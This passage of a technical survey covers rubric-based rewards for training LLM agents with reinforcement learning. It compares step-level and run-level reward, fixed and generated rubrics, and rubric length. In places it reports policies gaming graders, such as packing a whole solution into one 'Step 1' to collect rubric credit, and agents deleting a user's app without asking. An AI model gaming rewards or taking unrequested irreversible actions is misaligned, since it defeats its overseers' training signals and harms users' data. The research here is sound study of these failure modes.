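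That setting suggests another possible cause. An item that half the rollouts satisfy gives step-level advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The average of ten such items, if they are independent, typically differs from the group mean by only about 0.16. Step-level training may therefore have given the policy a training signal about three times as strong, which would also produce fast learning followed by an early collapse. Common optimisers would remove part of this difference by rescaling their updates, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model would still be weaker relative to the larger rewards. Repeating the comparison with advantages of equal size would show how much of the collapse comes from assigning rewards at the step level.

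With trajectory-level reward, groups of 48 rollouts consistently earned higher rewards than groups of 24. One reason is that failing a strict item ends the conversation, so fewer rollouts reach the later turns. If a fifth of the remaining rollouts ended at each turn, only about 20 of 48 would reach the fifth turn, or about 10 of 24.

The final model used trajectory-level reward and groups of 48. The table compares it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded runs, and with the model that served as its grader:

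| Benchmark | Initial fine-tuning | Further fine-tuning on the reinforcement-learning data | Checklist reinforcement learning | The grader itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn tool calls | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox (conversations with tools) | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

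Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by about 8 points on τ²-Bench, 10 on BFCL-V4 multi-turn and 12 on ToolSandbox. The policy also beat its small grader on everything except τ²-Bench, where conversations can be several times longer than those in training. When the researchers started from a stronger 8-billion-parameter model and used 5,000 conversations resembling those in τ²-Bench, reinforcement learning reached 41.4 on that benchmark, against 32.8 for fine-tuning on the same data.

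These improvements are substantial, and the grader takes little compute to run, although training still used 64 GPUs for 680 hours. The results show that checklist rewards work at trajectory level, but not how step-level reward would have done on the same benchmarks, because only the trajectory-level model was evaluated on them.

### Can one reward per run carry enough information?

One common argument for step-level reward is that a single reward per run is too sparse. That is true of a success-or-failure reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts has identical rewards, and so teaches the policy nothing, with probability

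p^G + (1 − p)^G

With a success rate of 10% and eight attempts, this happens 43% of the time.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) show how much a graded score helps. They trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries, sampling eight rewrites per question. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their reasons, which the researchers turned into a rubric of four items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

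| Reward | Groups with any difference in reward | Questions with an answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | n/a | 71.9% |
| Success or failure | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score plus expert rubric (best result) | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded retrieval score gave six times as many groups a learning signal, yet it did no better than searching with the user's own words. Adding the rubric barely increased the number of groups with a signal but improved the results, so the reward's content matters as well as its variation. Similarly, *DRACO* (2026), a method for agents on long tasks, instructs its rubric writer to prioritise items that the run in question fails, because an item that every rollout passes provides no signal.

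The query rewriter in Bansal and colleagues' experiment takes only one action, so the experiment can't compare step-level reward with run-level reward. It supports the "many items" half of Zhang and colleagues' recipe. It also weakens the sparsity argument for step-level reward, because a graded score for the whole run can distinguish between rollouts that all fail, though it can't identify which steps made them fail.

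### What a single reward gets wrong

*Dr.Credit* (2026) makes this objection for research agents, whose rubrics usually apply to the final answer. The shared advantage doesn't distinguish a search that found the key source from one that found nothing.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward for the final answer would misjudge individual steps in mathematics. They took 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model and had another model judge each step. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. A reward for the final answer would reinforce those steps. In solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% of the steps were right, but the same reward would penalise them.

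The 18.2% is a clearer sign of misplaced credit than the 49.9%, because the judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct. A sound deduction from an earlier mistake therefore counts as right. For the office assistant, the equivalent would be an accurate summary of the wrong contract, which would deserve little reward.

The remedy starts with a rubric for each problem. GPT-5 solves the problem several times, compares its correct and flawed solutions, and writes three types of item: recommended steps, mistakes to avoid and bonus insights. During training, a 20-billion-parameter grader decides whether each item applies to the policy's solution and, if so, identifies the step it concerns. That step gains credit if the item is a recommended step or a bonus insight, and loses credit if it is a mistake.

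The code then applies GRPO's normalisation to each step's credit, comparing it with the credit for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. The result is the step's rubric score.

The outcome has a separate term, the ordinary GRPO advantage for a correct answer and proper formatting. The text of each step receives the sum of the outcome advantage and that step's rubric advantage. Suppose a rollout ends in a wrong answer and has an outcome advantage of −0.6, but its second step earned more credit than most second steps and has a rubric advantage of +1.0. The update reinforces that step with a total advantage of +0.4, while any step with an average rubric score stays at −0.6.

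| Training reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Outcome only | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Outcome and rubric, one reward per run | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Outcome and rubric, separate rewards per step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last two rows use the same rubrics and grader, so this is one of the better comparisons of assignment levels. Step-level reward also made the model less likely to get stuck in loops of self-correction. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, this happened in 48.1% of attempts by the model trained with one rubric reward per run, compared with 26.5% with step-level reward.

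The method depends heavily on how it compares steps. Without the normalisation, the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell to 56.8, barely above where it started. Items that every rollout satisfied still earned credit, and the policy learned to put its whole solution under a single "Step 1" heading so that one step could collect all the credit. An agent with a scripting tool could probably do something similar by packing many operations into one call.

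Keeping the outcome term separate mattered much less. A variant that merged outcome and rubric into one number, and assigned it to the steps that some rubric item concerned, scored 72.1. If all those steps received the same amount, most of the improvement over 69.0 came from leaving out irrelevant text, and little from distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Xie and colleagues argue that a separate outcome term prevents a rollout from inflating its advantage by exploiting the rubric. The separation keeps rubric errors out of the outcome term, but the policy trains on the sum of the two, so a step that fools the grader still gains.

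In code generation, where unit tests check the result, step-level reward beat run-level rubric reward by only 0.2 to 1.5 points on four benchmarks. Compared with reward from the tests alone, it scored 1.9 points higher on one benchmark, about the same on two and 0.7 lower on the fourth. Xie and colleagues haven't tested it on tool use, where they expect answers and step boundaries to be less clean.

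### Step scores that must add up to the outcome

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use a search tool on questions that take several searches, such as one asking for the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. Under an outcome reward, an agent that correctly guesses 1755 gets the same full marks as one that first finds the university and then looks up the year.

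*ARCO* trains a second model, about the same size as the agent, to produce the step rewards. For each action, this rubric model reads the question and the run so far, writes three criteria for that action, and scores each one between −1 and 1. Their average is the step's score, *s_t*. No one labels the correct score for each step during reinforcement learning. Instead, the training penalises the rubric model when the step scores in a run don't add up to its outcome *R*, which is 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise:

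(Σ_t s_t − R)²

A successful run might score 0.3 for each of two searches and 0.4 for the answer, for a total of 1. In a failed run, a good first search could still score 0.3, but the later steps would then have to total −0.3 to bring the run's total to 0.

Each action's reward is the sum of its own score and all later scores. In the successful run, the rewards are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. In the failed run, the second and third actions score −0.1 and −0.2, so the rewards are 0, −0.3 and −0.2. The code compares each reward with the average for the same position in other runs, because first searches and final answers tend to score in different ranges.

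The first action's reward is the sum of all the scores, which equals the outcome if the constraint holds exactly. The good first search in the failed run therefore gets 0, as it would with an outcome reward. Only later actions get more specific credit.

The constraint also doesn't determine how to divide the outcome. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 fit a success as well as 0, 0 and 1 do, so the researchers first train the rubric model on criteria and scores that GPT-5.4 wrote for sample runs. They then train the agent on outcomes alone for a few epochs, which gives the rubric model time to adjust before the agent trains on its scores.

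The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on 500 questions per dataset. For each alternative type of reward, it gives the best result among the methods Tian and colleagues tested.

| Dataset and agent | Outcome only | Rubric, one reward per run | *ARCO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0 | 30.2 | 36.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
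| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2 | 53.8 | 59.6 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 | 16.0 | 21.6 |

*ARCO* beats the best run-level rubric by 0.8 to 6.2 points, but that gap overstates the benefit of step-level reward. The run-level rubrics did worse than outcome-only training in five of the six comparisons. They also used a fixed commercial grader, while *ARCO*'s rubric model kept learning from the agent's latest runs. *ARCO* beats outcome-only training by 1.4 to 2.8 points. With 500 questions, a difference of that size could be chance in any one comparison, though *ARCO* leads in all six.

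Step-level scores weren't enough by themselves. AgentPRM, which estimates the value of each step without written criteria and keeps its scoring model fixed while the agent trains, scored below the better outcome-only method in all six comparisons. Tian and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, which would hide a later collapse, so we can't tell from these results whether *ARCO* is stable over long training.

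### A small reward for each tool call

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, score each tool call by asking whether it made real progress on the task and whether the agent used the tool properly. The call earns 1 only if both answers are yes. This is a fixed two-item rubric applied to each call. To reduce the computation needed for scoring, a large model labels 10,000 sample runs, and a 3-billion-parameter model learns to predict the labels for search calls. Scoring every call with the smaller model added about 9% to the time for each training step.

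Ma and colleagues keep the reward for a correct final answer dominant by multiplying the tool-call scores by 0.01 in GRPO and by 0.05 in PPO, an older method that trains a separate network to predict rewards. Higher weights put too much emphasis on tool use. Even at these low weights, adding the scores raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points over outcome-only training in all eight combinations of two tasks (search and mathematics with code), two model sizes and two training methods. In a test with more varied tools, such as library management and travel booking, the F1 score rose from 39.7 to 43.3.

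One of their experiments holds the judgements fixed and changes only where the reward goes. Combining the same model's scores for individual calls into one score for the run did slightly better than rewarding the answer alone, but worse than giving each call its own score. A different reward model, which judged the whole run at once, did worse than rewarding the answer alone. The experiment covers only one small model on search tasks, but its result is the opposite of Zhang and colleagues'.

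Ma and colleagues also found that pooling all the calls in a group and normalising their scores together taught the policy to call tools less often. Later calls tend to score lower because earlier errors accumulate, so pooling put longer runs at a disadvantage. Comparing each call only with calls at the same position raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%. In a related comparison, agents made 2.7 calls per question with this method and 2.4 with pooling.

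### Why the results differ

| | Length of task | Final answer checked separately | Result of step-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversations of up to 30 turns | No | Learned fastest, then collapsed first |
| Xie and colleagues | On average 1.6 to 3.6 steps per solution | Yes | 2.8 to 3.6 points above the same rubrics with one reward per run |
| Tian and colleagues | At most 3 or 6 searches | Yes | 1.4 to 2.8 points above outcome only |
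| Ma and colleagues | At most 3 or 5 tool calls | Yes | 1.2 to 2.2 points above outcome only |

A weak grader is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Xie and colleagues switched to a grader as small as the one Zhang and colleagues used, step-level reward still scored 70.9, compared with 69.0 for one rubric reward per run. But Xie and colleagues' grader had the easier task of checking whether a solution contained a particular algebraic step, whereas Zhang and colleagues' had to judge a long conversation in which another model invented some of the tool outputs. Zhang and colleagues expect that step-level reward could become practical if the noise were low enough.

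Step-level training can fail without normalisation, as it did when Xie and colleagues removed it. Comparing steps by position works reasonably well when most runs follow a similar order. In the office task, though, step 3 might be a deletion in one rollout and a file read in another, and comparing them would partly measure which kind of action usually scores higher. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing rollouts on the same item. Another solution is to compare only steps that start from the same situation, as GiGPO does, according to *TRCA* (2026). That requires rollouts to pass through matching situations, which is less likely in open-ended conversations.

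The effect of task length is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues found larger gains on benchmarks whose solutions had more steps, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six benchmarks. This fits the argument for step-level reward, since a single reward for the whole run is less informative about each step when the run is longer. But even the benchmark with the longest solutions averaged fewer than four steps. The favourable results all come from short tasks, and the one experiment here with long conversations ended in collapse.

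The most important difference seems to be whether there is a checkable answer. In all three favourable studies, the reward includes a comparison with a known answer, so a policy that scores well with the step grader but gets the answer wrong still loses reward. Zhang and colleagues' agents were trained without this check. If the grader wrongly passed some behaviour, the policy could keep learning it, and step-level reward would have reinforced that behaviour faster.

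However, an anchor doesn't guarantee success. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) notes that ToRL, which trains models to solve problems with a code interpreter, did worse with added penalties for code that failed to run. Run-level reward can also be unstable. *ASTRA* (2026) normally trains agents on one score per run that combines task completion with efficiency, and training with that score stayed stable. When its researchers rewarded completion alone, the agents made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. When they rewarded efficiency alone, the agents became too cautious and training also collapsed, though later.

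The office assistant most resembles Zhang and colleagues' agents, because no stored answer can settle whether it did the whole job well. Judgements such as whether the summary was discreet are therefore probably safer as part of one reward for the run. A step-level penalty makes more sense for something code can verify exactly, such as a deletion with no earlier request for confirmation. Ma and colleagues' results suggest giving that penalty a small weight at first.

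The wording of an item affects which steps are penalised. If the item is "asks before deleting" and the assistant never asks, Zhang and colleagues' step-level formula penalises every step at which the item was open, including harmless file reads. With Xie and colleagues' method, the grader may find no step to attach the missing request to, and the deletion then goes unpenalised. Wording the item as a mistake, "deletes a file without asking", ties the penalty to the deletion.

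## Should the rubric be the same for every task or written for each one?

A rubric item can be general, like "deletes a file without asking", which applies to any task in which an agent can delete files, or specific to one folder, like "opens `draft_v3` before deleting `draft_v2`". Designers can write general items once, check them carefully and use them throughout training. Specific items fit the task better, but training involves thousands of tasks, so a model usually has to write them.

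### The range of options

The simplest option is a single fixed rubric, such as the two questions that Ma et al. ask about every tool call. *RUBAS* uses fixed templates, which a model fills in for each task. *SCRIBE*, from January 2026, picks criteria from a library according to the skill involved, so tasks that need the same skill can share them. Gunjal et al. and Zhang et al. have a model write a whole rubric for each prompt or conversation before training starts. In *ARCO*, by Tian et al., a model writes new criteria for every action the agent takes.

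Other researchers let the rubric change during training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) trains a research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. At each training step, a model compares several of the agent's answers to the same question and writes new rubric items about their strengths and weaknesses. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) stores past diagnoses and rubric edits, which a model consults before each revision. *RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) usually replaces an item only when every response in the group gets full marks on it.

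The main advantage of a fixed rubric is that people can check it. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 155,000 rubric items for 20,166 prompts, and reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 400 hours. Evolving rubrics are harder to check because their text keeps changing. *AMARIS* made 3,480 edits over three training runs.

Fixed items also make progress easier to follow. If every task includes an item that checks whether the agent asks before deleting something, developers can plot how often the agent passes it. When the items change, a falling reward may mean either that the agent got worse or that the rubric got harder.

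GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so two tasks can have entirely different rubrics without distorting the advantages used in the training update. The advantages can be distorted if rollouts of the same task are graded on different criteria, as may happen when a model writes the rubric after seeing each run. One rollout can then score higher because its criteria were easier.

Fixed rubrics are also cheaper. *AMARIS* uses about 2.7 million tokens per training step to analyse responses and revise a shared rubric, or more than a billion over 400 steps. Running this in the background doesn't remove the cost of the tokens, but it added only about 5% to the training time, compared with 92% when training waited for each revision.

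The argument for task-specific items is that a general item leaves the grader to decide how it applies to the task. "The email contains nothing confidential that the recipient doesn't need" is a sound rule, but the grader has to work out which facts in this folder are confidential and what this accountant needs. If the item instead says that the email must not include the payroll figures, the grader mostly has to check whether they appear.

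### Shared rubrics against specific ones

Several studies test some version of this choice. They differ in what the policy does and in what exactly they hold fixed:

| Study | What the policy does | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Writes text | One generic rubric or one per prompt | One per prompt did better |
| *RARE* | Writes text (video scripts) | One rubric per type of video or one per request | 72.8 or 72.0 |
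| *AMARIS* | Writes text | One rubric per domain or one per prompt, both frozen | 53.1 or 53.4 |
| *DR Tulu* | Acts as a search agent, but the grader scores only its final answer | General grading prompt or one rubric per question | 54.8 or up to 56.7 |
| *ARCO* | Acts as a search agent, with a score for each action | Three fixed criteria or new ones per action | 38.0 or 42.8 on HotpotQA; 63.8 or 65.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA |
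| *RUBAS* | Acts as an agent with many tools | Fixed or model-chosen weights | Fixed weights 0.1 to 3.0 points safer |

The *AMARIS* figures are plain averages over seven benchmarks, and the *ARCO* figures are for the agent based on Qwen3-4B.

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that effective training needs a rubric for each prompt, but the generic and prompt-specific rubrics they compared differed in more than how well they fit the prompt. The generic items, such as whether the response is concise, all had equal weight. The prompt-specific rubrics drew on reference answers, so they contained information about the right answer.

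That information added about four points to the policy's score in their smaller medical experiment. This is slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of six rubric writers that all worked without references (34.2% and 31.1%).

*DR Tulu* more cleanly separates the effect of tailoring a rubric to each question from the effect of giving the rubric writer more information. Shao and colleagues trained the same starting model for 500 steps with three kinds of static reward. A general grading prompt barely changed the average over four benchmarks, from 54.7 to 54.8. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question from memory raised the average to 55.6, and rubrics it wrote after searching the web for relevant documents raised it to 56.7.

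These averages combine a gain on one benchmark with an average loss on the other three. The training questions in this experiment were all scientific, and all three rewards improved the score on a test of summarising scientific literature by 7 to 10 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average fell from 48.5 to 46.2 with the general prompt and to 46.3 with the rubrics from memory, but only to 48.0 with the search-based rubrics. So the search-based rubrics mostly prevented losses outside the training domain, where writing a separate rubric for each question without new information hardly helped.

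*RARE* provides the best comparison of shared and specific rubrics that start from similar information. GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each script request, and the researchers condensed these into a six-item rubric for each of three types of video. The shared rubrics did 0.8 points better than the specific ones, averaged over four training seeds. In *AMARIS*, a shared rubric did almost as well as the individual rubrics that came with the training data. But these rubrics were shared only within science or within animated scripts. A single rubric for every tool an office assistant can use would have to cover much more varied behaviour.

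Only *ARCO* compares fixed and generated criteria for individual actions. The largest difference was 4.8 points, on HotpotQA with Qwen, and the others were much smaller. With Llama on the same dataset, fixed criteria scored 35.0 and generated ones 36.4. The gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA with Qwen was also 1.4 points, small enough to be chance. On MuSiQue with Qwen, the two versions were level on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

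It also isn't clear that the fixed criteria did badly on HotpotQA because they were fixed. A version with no written criteria, in which the model predicted each step's score directly, reached 39.8 with Qwen, beating the fixed criteria. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 62.4 and lost to them. The generated criteria were also only moderately specific. Given a set of criteria and four actions from the same run, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching action 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

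The *RUBAS* comparison tests only the weights, because a model wrote the items in both conditions. It does not show whether designers could also fix the items in advance.

### Revising the rubric during training

As a policy improves, all its rollouts start to pass the easier items, which then contribute nothing to the advantages. The policy may also develop faults that the rubric writer didn't anticipate. For example, a research agent may copy passages from its sources word for word to make its citations look precise. Shao and colleagues' rubric writer can then add an item that penalises copying.

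The method keeps the initial search-based items throughout training and adds new ones. After each step, it removes any new item on which all the answers scored the same, and keeps a limited number of the new items with the most varied scores. Without the new items, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

Wu and colleagues ask a more useful question, which is whether the benefit comes from changing the rubric or from ending up with a better one. They took the final rubric from a complete *AMARIS* run, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from the start. These are again averages over seven text benchmarks:

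| Rubric used in training | One per domain | One per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric, frozen | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Revised without a record of earlier steps | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Final rubric from a full run, frozen | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| Revised with the record | 54.8 | 55.1 |

The frozen final rubric kept almost 90% of the improvement. The remaining difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points is too small to interpret without repeated training runs. A developer who wants an auditable rubric could therefore let it evolve during one run, have people check the final version, and then train a fresh policy on it, although this requires a second training run.

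*RARE* found a larger benefit from revision. Its scores rose by 1.1 points with shared rubrics and by 3.8 points with rubrics for each request. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement items and scored the test scripts, which might have inflated these figures. But five doctoral students also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their origin. They preferred the script from the evolving rubric in 38 pairs and the other script in 13, and were undecided on nine.

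Replacement items that penalised a flaw in the current scripts led to an average score of 75.8, while those that rewarded a desirable quality led to 74.0. Gunjal and colleagues had found that "pitfall" items made no difference, and their policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench prompts with or without them. The tasks differ, but a plausible explanation is that Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writer had to guess in advance what would go wrong, whereas the one in *RARE* could read the policy's mistakes. Designers of agent rubrics could do the same by collecting trial runs before writing prohibitions.

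Revising rubrics may not help in general. *ARCO* compares three ways to write rubrics for a search agent's whole run, all with a frozen commercial grader. A rubric written before training beat one that evolved in the style of *DR Tulu* in all six combinations of dataset and model, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. It also beat a rubric written after each run in five of the six. In *RARE*, an adapted version of the *DR Tulu* method scored 70.4, while frozen rubrics scored 72.0. Both teams adapted the *DR Tulu* method as a baseline for their own, so they may not have tuned it well. Still, the gain Shao and colleagues report has not carried over to these settings.

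Revising the rubric can also remove safety items that are still needed. Suppose all eight rollouts of the office task ask before deleting anything. Under the rule in *RARE*, the confirmation item is now eligible for replacement. Removing it doesn't affect that update, because an item that every rollout passes provides no learning signal. But if a later rollout deletes a file without asking, nothing in the rubric will penalise it.

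Something like this happened in *AMARIS*. In a sample of its shared rubrics, safety items fell from an average of 4.0 early in training to 2.2 at the end, while bonus items for extras such as illustrative examples rose from about 1 to 6.6. Wu and colleagues see this as a healthy shift from basic compliance towards quality. That may be right for science questions, but it would be a bad default for an agent with access to a company's files. The scripts in *RARE* mostly kept meeting the requirements that had been replaced, but this was over two passes through the training data, and a relapse in that setting does no harm.

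### How generated rubrics go wrong

The easiest errors to catch are references to things that don't exist. If an item requires the assistant to set `notify_user` to true and the email tool has no such parameter, every run fails the item. The item then can't distinguish good runs from bad ones, and if it is a veto item, it gives every run the lowest score, so the policy learns nothing from the task. An item that forbids a nonexistent parameter is harder to notice because every run passes it, and it makes the rubric look safer than it is. Code can find both kinds of error by checking items against each tool's list of parameters, and *RUBAS* filters its rubrics this way.

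Code can't check whether a rubric item requires the right thing. A rubric writer given one reference answer may turn that answer's details into requirements. The dose of 150 mEq in Gunjal and colleagues' bicarbonate rubric came from the reference answer, so a response with a different cautious dose fails that item even if a doctor would accept it. For the office assistant, a model could turn the deletions in a reference run into the item "deletes the three old drafts", which an assistant that stops to ask would fail. Zhang and colleagues tell their rubric writer to accept any procedure that reaches the same result, but that doesn't help when the item shouldn't require that result.

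The two sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print contain subtler mistakes. One is for a chemistry question about "immulcifiers", presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and it repeats the word in an item for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. The other has a pitfall item that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". The training code gives credit for satisfying a pitfall item, on the assumption that its wording describes good behaviour. A grader who read this item literally would reward an answer for omitting those risks.

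Rubrics can also be too lenient. The researchers behind *RUBAS* tested for this with 200 training tasks, of which 50 were benign, 50 sensitive and 100 harmful. People went through GPT-5.1's rubrics and corrected items that were ambiguous, illogical, too permissive or at odds with the environment. The researchers then sampled eight rollouts per task, scored them with each version of the rubric, and averaged the eight scores. The table shows how far apart these averages were, on a scale from −1 to 1:

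| Rubrics compared | Benign | Sensitive | Harmful | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human-revised | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and human-revised | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-397B and human-revised | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and its own repeat attempts | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter than GPT-5.1's. This may be partly because GPT-5.1 was instructed to write a minimal rubric and enable only the checks a task needs.

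GPT-5.1 came closest to the human version overall, but it had an advantage because people had edited its rubrics instead of writing their own. Asking GPT-5.1 for a second rubric changed the scores about as much as having a person correct the first one (last row). Disagreement was greatest on sensitive tasks, the category that includes the office assistant. The 0.19 difference there is larger than the 0.15 the assistant gained by asking for confirmation when confirmation was an ordinary item.

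Even so, these distances are a poor guide to the effect on training. If a lenient rubric adds 0.19 to every rollout's score, GRPO subtracts it again and the policy learns the same thing. The researchers also averaged the eight scores before comparing them, which can hide errors that do matter. Suppose one rubric gives 1 to the four rollouts that ask first and 0 to the four that don't, while another does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so the measured distance is zero, yet they would train opposite behaviour. It would be better to test whether the two rubrics rank each task's rollouts in the same order.

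### Combining fixed safety items with generated ones

Suppose the office assistant's designers write three fixed safety items. The assistant must get approval before any irreversible action, share nothing confidential that the recipient doesn't need, and make no claim that the tool outputs contradict. Separately, a model reads the request and a reference run and generates four items: the assistant lists the folder, opens `draft_v3` before deleting `draft_v2`, deletes the three old drafts, and names all the deleted files in its email. Here is how some possible runs would fare:

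| What the assistant does | Fixed items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the right drafts without asking | Fails one | Passes all |
| Gets approval, then deletes `draft_v2` without opening `draft_v3` | Passes all | Fails one |
| Gets approval, but leaves a deleted file out of the email | Passes all | Fails one |
| Lists the folder, asks which files to delete, and waits | Passes all | Fails three |

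The fixed items can't cover how two particular drafts relate to each other. The generated items omit approval because it appeared in neither the request nor the reference run.

The "clear unnecessary files" case from *RUBAS* shows why an agent needs both fixed and task-specific rubric items. The task was to free up space on a phone, and several comparison models deleted a banking app used a week earlier. The model trained with *RUBAS* asked first, but only because it reasoned that no tool could show the size of each app. The search tool that the other models had called returned both the size and the date of last use. This run would get full marks on a fixed item for asking first. A task-specific item, such as "looks up the apps' sizes and last use before asking", would be needed to detect that the model had left the user to do work it could have done itself.

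*DR Tulu* is the closest existing design to such a hybrid, because it keeps its initial items permanently and changes the ones it adds later. But models generate both sets, the permanent items differ from question to question, and none of them governs what the agent may do with its tools. *RUBAS* has fixed dimensions, weights and templates, but it uses GPT-5.1 to select which safety checks to switch on, with instructions to disable most of them for benign tasks. If the office task were labelled benign, the confirmation item might never appear. None of these studies compares training the same agent on fixed safety items, on generated items, and on both, so the case for combining them still rests mostly on the weaknesses of each.

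Combining fixed safety items with task-specific ones may not work if the fixed items are diluted. If all items have equal weight, three safety items make up 43% of a seven-item rubric but only 10% of a thirty-item one, so a rubric writer could weaken them just by adding more items. Giving the fixed items a set share of the total score prevents this, as does making the most serious ones vetoes.

A rubric that combines fixed and generated items also needs a rule for fixed items that don't apply. Suppose two rollouts each pass three of four generated items. One asks for approval before deleting some files, so it also passes the fixed approval item and scores 4 out of 5, or 0.80. The other deletes nothing. If the code leaves the approval item out of its total, it scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75, which is lower only because it did nothing risky. Counting the item as passed gives both rollouts 0.80.

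Generated items can contradict fixed ones. For example, a fixed item may require the assistant to wait for approval before deleting drafts, while a generated item reads "deletes the three old drafts." An assistant that is still waiting for approval would lose marks on the generated item for following the fixed one. Changing the generated item to "deletes no drafts except those the user has approved" removes the conflict. A model could look for such conflicts before training starts, and people would then need to read only the items it flags.

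## How many items does a rubric need?

Adding fixed safety items to generated ones makes a rubric longer. Each extra item takes time to grade and reduces the weight of the others. Most designers choose the number of items without testing alternatives, but Tian and colleagues varied it for the search agent in *ARCO*, which normally has three criteria per action.

### Three criteria per action or nine?

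They kept one set of sample runs, had GPT-5.4 write 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 criteria for each action in it, and repeated the training each time. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 500 HotpotQA questions:

| Criteria per action | Exactly correct answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 53.52 |
| 3 | 42.8% | 55.07 |
| 5 | 41.4% | 54.30 |
| 7 | 40.6% | 53.63 |
| 9 | 42.4% | 55.15 |

Three criteria give the highest accuracy, but they beat nine by only two questions, and nine has a marginally higher F1. With 500 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2.2 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst rows. The sweep suggests that a short rubric loses little, at least on this task, but it doesn't establish that three is the best number.

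One reason is that the extra criteria mostly repeated the others. When Tian and colleagues grouped the criteria by meaning, nine criteria covered about three distinct themes on average, and their figures imply that three criteria covered about two. The model usually paraphrased, and word-for-word copies were rare, although one sample step had seven. Tian and colleagues interpret this repetition as a way to give important themes more weight. That may be so, but an explicit weight would have the same effect and be easier to inspect.

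The sweep's results may not hold for a grader that checks nine items one by one, because *ARCO*'s rubric model reads an action with all its criteria once and produces every score from a single summary of that text. They also may not hold for agents that take other kinds of action, since the agent in the sweep only searches and answers. A search query can go wrong in fewer ways than an email, which can have the wrong recipient, contents, attachment or timing.

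*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) builds rubrics for comparing images and reports better results when more candidate rubrics go into the final one. For each pair of images that people have already ranked, a model writes several candidate rubrics that explain the preference. Another model merges the candidates that pass a check into one rubric. An 8-billion-parameter grader then agreed with human preferences 69.8% of the time with one candidate per pair, 70.2% with five, 72.1% with ten and 74.4% with twenty.

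These numbers are counts of candidate items, which are merged into one rubric and not scored separately. The grader reads the merged rubric and picks one of two images. The same rubric has to serve every prompt in the dataset, so more candidates probably help it cover qualities that matter in different images, such as lighting, layout and legible text. *ARCO*'s criteria need to cover only one action. The two results are compatible if a designer should consider many items and keep few.

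Published rubrics vary widely in length. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) trains on at most five criteria in each group, choosing those with the most points, and keeps the longer original list for evaluation. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted half the items from 60 rubrics written by human experts. This removed 7.3 items on average, which suggests that the full rubrics averaged about 15.

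| Source of the rubric | What the grader scores | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | One tool call | 2 |
| Tian and colleagues | One agent action | 3 |
| Bansal and colleagues | One rewritten search query | 4, worth up to 2 points each |
| *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* | One response | Up to 5 per group of criteria |
| *RARE*, shared rubrics | One video script | 6 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | One answer | About 8 on average |
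| Human experts, in Aich and colleagues | One finished professional or computing task | About 15 on average |

The rubrics for single actions are the shortest, which makes sense because one action has less to check than a finished piece of work.

### Noise, dilution and ties

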